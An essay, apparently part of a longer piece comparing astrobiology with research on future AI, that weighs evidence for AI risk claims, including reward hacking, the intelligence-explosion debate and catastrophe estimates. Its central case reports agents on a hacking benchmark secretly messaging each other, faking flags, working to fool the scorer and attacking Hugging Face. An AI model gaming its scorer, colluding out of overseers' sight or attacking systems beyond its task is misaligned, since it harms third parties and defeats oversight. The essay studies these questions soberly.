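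Some people who made this claim had no system to test it on. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed idealised agents too powerful for any computer to run. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that would let an agent alter its own observations, and argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use it to feed itself rewards. In 2016 a group led by the AI researcher Dario Amodei predicted that such "reward hacking" would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

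A small calculation shows why ability might matter. Suppose one strategy in a thousand earns full marks by a trick, and honest strategies always earn less. An agent that tries $n$ strategies at random and keeps the one with the highest score will end up with a trick with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

For ten strategies that is about 1%, and for ten thousand it is 99.995%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the prediction assumes the agent chooses by score alone. If the agent also rejects strategies its designers would object to, a better search need not lead to more cheating.

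One small early confirmation came in 2016, when a program that OpenAI was training to play a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more points than finishing the race.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger test happened by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible, which their designers hadn't intended.

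In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they began a large joint effort to fool it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues think the agents did this mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

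This is considerably better evidence for the prediction than the boat. The agents targeted the measure itself, and they did so outside the test, against a real company, while recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In the forum discussion attached to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader gives about the right amount of credit. He says that people had predicted the broad pattern long ago, but that he had made no accurate predictions of the details.

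The impossible tasks suggest a narrower explanation, that the incident may show only what agents do when they can't get a good score without cheating. An agent with an impossible task can't score anything honestly, so in the calculation above even a poor trick would be the better choice. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given such tasks. The test instructions had also told them to hack. Researchers could check this explanation by giving the same agents only solvable tasks and counting how many still targeted the scorer.

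The number of agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that a single internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents also communicated with one another, so their behaviour was not independent. Seven hundred copies of one model provide little more than one observation of how AI systems in general behave, just as two million species with one ancestor provide only one observation of whether life needs DNA.

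Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer. So the incident gives much less support to another common prediction, that capable systems will deliberately mislead the people overseeing them. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

The implications for far stronger systems are less clear. A stronger agent might find subtler ways to cheat, or it might have learned to care about what its designers wanted, and the incident fits both possibilities. The incident was also conspicuous partly because the agents had made a mistake. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented the extra check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. A better-informed agent might have done that, and there would have been no attack on Hugging Face to investigate.

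Research on future AI therefore produces results that people can check, at least about existing systems. Those results are only indirect evidence about superhuman AI, just as exoplanet surveys are only indirect evidence about how often life starts.

### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

Critics often say that researchers on future AI fail the remaining condition, because nothing that happens seems to lower their estimate of the danger. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi observes that, sixty years later, nobody had seen sustained self-improvement of this kind, a machine with autonomous strategic awareness, or a machine whose aims were lethally wrong and impossible to correct. Defenders reply that absence of evidence is not evidence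 of absence, but El Louadi answers that an absence this long should make people more sceptical.

He is right that the slogan is a poor defence. But, as with Europa's ocean, a failed search is weak evidence of absence if it had little chance of succeeding. On Good's account, an intelligence explosion can't begin until some machine is better than people at designing machines. No such machine existed for most of those sixty years, so the lack of an explosion in that time is almost no evidence against a future one. There would be much stronger evidence against it if machines came to do most AI research and progress did not accelerate.

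El Louadi also notes that annual gains on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose steeply. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the 100% maximum. His evidence also ends in November 2025. Eight months later, hundreds of agents organised a project lasting several days that no person had assigned to them. The project was neither lethal nor an intelligence explosion, but it is hard to reconcile with his description of current models as narrow statistical artefacts, so critics also have to revise their claims.

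### Checkpoints and climate models

Richards and colleagues give better criticism, because they say what would change their minds. A superintelligent AI could do without people only once mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping ran without them. To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. They call such developments checkpoints, and think people would see them coming. Until then, they accept some research on extinction from AI but don't want governments to treat that risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because attention is limited, they would rather it went to surveillance, manipulation and other harms that AI already causes.

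Nielsen answers that the worst dangers might not pass through those checkpoints. He worries less about machines escaping control than about the destructive power that very capable AI would give to anyone who used it. One of his examples is mirror bacteria, which such AI might make easier to create. A person who wanted to make them would not need an automated economy. He also doubts that institutions can always deal with problems as they arise. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

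Leahy's mistake shows that an expert can be wrong about a sudden advance, which few people would deny. The point about misuse is stronger, but Richards and colleagues could accept most of it. They already count people misusing AI among the most serious risks, and add that it doesn't require superintelligence. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and disagree mainly about whether research and regulation should be organised around systems that don't exist yet.

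Nielsen compares the present dispute to early climate science, a comparison that does not depend on astrobiology. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. Knut Ångström objected a few years later that carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the heat it could. An experiment seemed to confirm this, because removing a third of the gas from a tube hardly changed how much heat was absorbed. The result was misleading because heat escapes to space from the thin upper air, where extra carbon dioxide does absorb more heat. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at the stage of Arrhenius and Ångström, when able people disagreed because they trusted different simple models.

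Arrhenius's work is a good precedent for the legitimacy of research on future AI, because he was doing science in 1896 although nobody could yet settle whether he was right. But he was working with the known physics of heat and gases, and no comparable theory covers superhuman AI. Nielsen himself points to another difference: a superintelligence might do something decisive that people can't predict, because it is more intelligent than they are. Astrobiologists studying Martian chemistry also face unconceived alternatives, but not because the chemistry is more intelligent than they are.

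Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide the most systematic evidence against the field. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to substantiate them. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. Nielsen concedes part of this, since he finds much of the writing on the subject bombastic and overconfident. But the review covers only papers about existential risk in two journal databases, searched in September 2024, and leaves out the preprints where much of the experimental work on AI safety appears. It is therefore a poor basis for judging experiments on reward hacking, though its warning about papers that describe scenarios is fair.

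Even when evidence arrives, people can disagree about whether it requires anyone to change their views. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models understood human values much better than Eliezer Yudkowsky and other early writers on AI risk had led people to expect. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable machine to understand what people value, and had doubted only that it would act accordingly. If so, he had nothing to revise, but if Barnett is right, a prediction failed and Yudkowsky reinterpreted it. Astronomers looking for the planet Vulcan had less room for this kind of dispute because they had published the dates when they expected to see it.

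Some research on future AI meets this condition, because the researchers say what evidence would change their minds and then look for it. Other researchers describe futures that no observation could count against.

### An object that people have to build

If there is life on Europa, it already has a definite chemistry, and nothing astrobiologists write can change that chemistry. A general AI, by contrast, will exist only if people build it, and they could build it in many ways.

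This helps researchers in one respect, because they can experiment on simpler systems along the way. But a claim about "superhuman AI" is about whichever design people eventually choose, and they haven't chosen yet. Claims of the form "if you train an agent in this way, it will do that" avoid this difficulty. Ring and Orseau's argument has this form, since it covers agents designed to maximise reward, whether or not anybody builds them.

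Forecasts can also change what people build. Bareis and colleagues describe stories about catastrophic AI as performative, meaning that they help bring about policies and expectations whether or not they are true. Their examples include a Californian bill that would have made companies responsible for harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which the governor rejected in 2024. Precautions against unseen things can be reasonable, as with the law on Martian samples. But it is hard to judge afterwards whether a warning was right, because if people take care and nothing goes wrong, the warning may look foolish. Programmers spent years before January 2000 fixing the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, so the lack of a disaster hardly proves there had been no danger. Yet Nielsen mentions that people recall the panic over the bug to dismiss worries about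 superintelligence.

Warnings and safety research can backfire as well. Nielsen argues that training models with human feedback, a technique developed by the safety researcher Paul Christiano and others, made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed and so helped to start a race towards superintelligence. He believes many people working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have made disaster more likely, though he says he hopes he is wrong. His objection is to the consequences of the research. A field can meet all three conditions and still be one that people would be better off without, as the researchers who gave up work on mirror bacteria concluded about their own.

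### Money and access

Many of the people who study what future AI will do work for AI companies, which sell the systems these people study. NASA would like to find life on Mars, but it has no comparable commercial interest in the result.

Critics and defenders both use this as an argument. El Louadi thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from the power that a few companies already have, but Nielsen thinks the money mostly pushes people to dismiss the danger or to do the kinds of safety work that help sell products. Both may be right about some people. Neither argument bears on whether the dangers are real, because people with bad motives are sometimes correct.

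Access is the more damaging part of the problem. When Madhusudhan's team reported a possible sign of life on K2-18b, other astronomers could reanalyse the data. But OpenAI set the dates and questions that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and could remove any non-public information from what they published. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit, and they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. According to passages quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, they couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers. Nobody outside the company can repeat the most striking result in the field. This lack of access counts against research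 on future AI on the second condition, though better access would largely fix it.

### Whether present systems are a fair sample

Research on future AI has its own N = 1 problem. Today's leading language models have similar designs and learn from much the same human writing, so a behaviour they all share may be an accident of how people build AI in the 2020s. Later systems might work quite differently. The July incident may not be representative even of current AI, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a prototype that the company did not intend to release.

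That weakens every inference from present systems to superhuman ones. But AI researchers have an advantage over biologists, because companies release new models every few months and researchers can see whether a behaviour persists, grows or disappears as ability increases. A trend across many models is better evidence than any number of tests on one, although the trend may not continue after somebody invents a new method.

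### The cost of waiting

Discovering microbes on Europa a century late would be a pity, but probably not a disaster. The first superhuman AI, like the first mirror bacterium, might itself be the danger. How much this matters depends on the chance of a clear warning while people can still act, the quantity called $q$ in the discussion of mirror life. Richards and colleagues' checkpoints amount to a claim that $q$ is high for AI. Nielsen's doubts about institutions amount to a claim that it is low. (Neither puts it in these terms.)

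The events of 2026 offer a little evidence. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack. This was a warning of sorts, but it didn't prevent the attack. Warning signs raise $q$ only if somebody notices them and responds in time.

The harm that waiting could do is a reason to begin research early, and it applies to AI far more than to most of astrobiology. But it is not evidence that any particular prediction is true. Richards and colleagues compare the appeal to extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Answering this comparison requires independent evidence about how likely the catastrophe is, as it does for mirror bacteria, and for superhuman AI that evidence is thin.

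### Estimates of catastrophe

People who accept that a field is legitimate can easily come to accept its numerical estimates too. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the risk into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
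| People can build sufficiently capable AI, at a realistic cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building safe versions is much harder than building attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This goes on until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Doubling both of the 40% figures would give 21%, and halving them would give 1.3%. No experiment so far rules out either change. By the following year, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. His method is much better than a bare guess because critics can see which step to dispute, but the result is no more reliable than its least certain inputs.

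Groups of forecasters don't agree either. In a tournament held in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months and remained far apart. Neither a record of predicting elections nor expertise in building AI shows that someone can predict extinction. As with the polls on extraterrestrial life, the respondents had much the same evidence, and none of them had observed an example of what they were asked about.

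Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think there is a more basic problem than missing data. Assigning probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes, and nobody can write the full list for advanced AI. This closely resembles the problem of unconceived alternatives in the search for life, though they don't make the comparison. An analyst who hasn't thought of some kind of disaster will leave it out of the total risk, but may also overlook a safeguard, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

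Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write detailed scenarios of disaster while a separate group, trained in insurance, estimates how likely and how costly each would be. As a precedent, the American programme for terrorism insurance has asked insurers to work out their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers can do that without believing the bomb will ever go off. The method would make estimates about AI easier to criticise and compare, and Carpenter and colleagues think it could restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. It can't help with a disaster that none of the scenario writers imagines.
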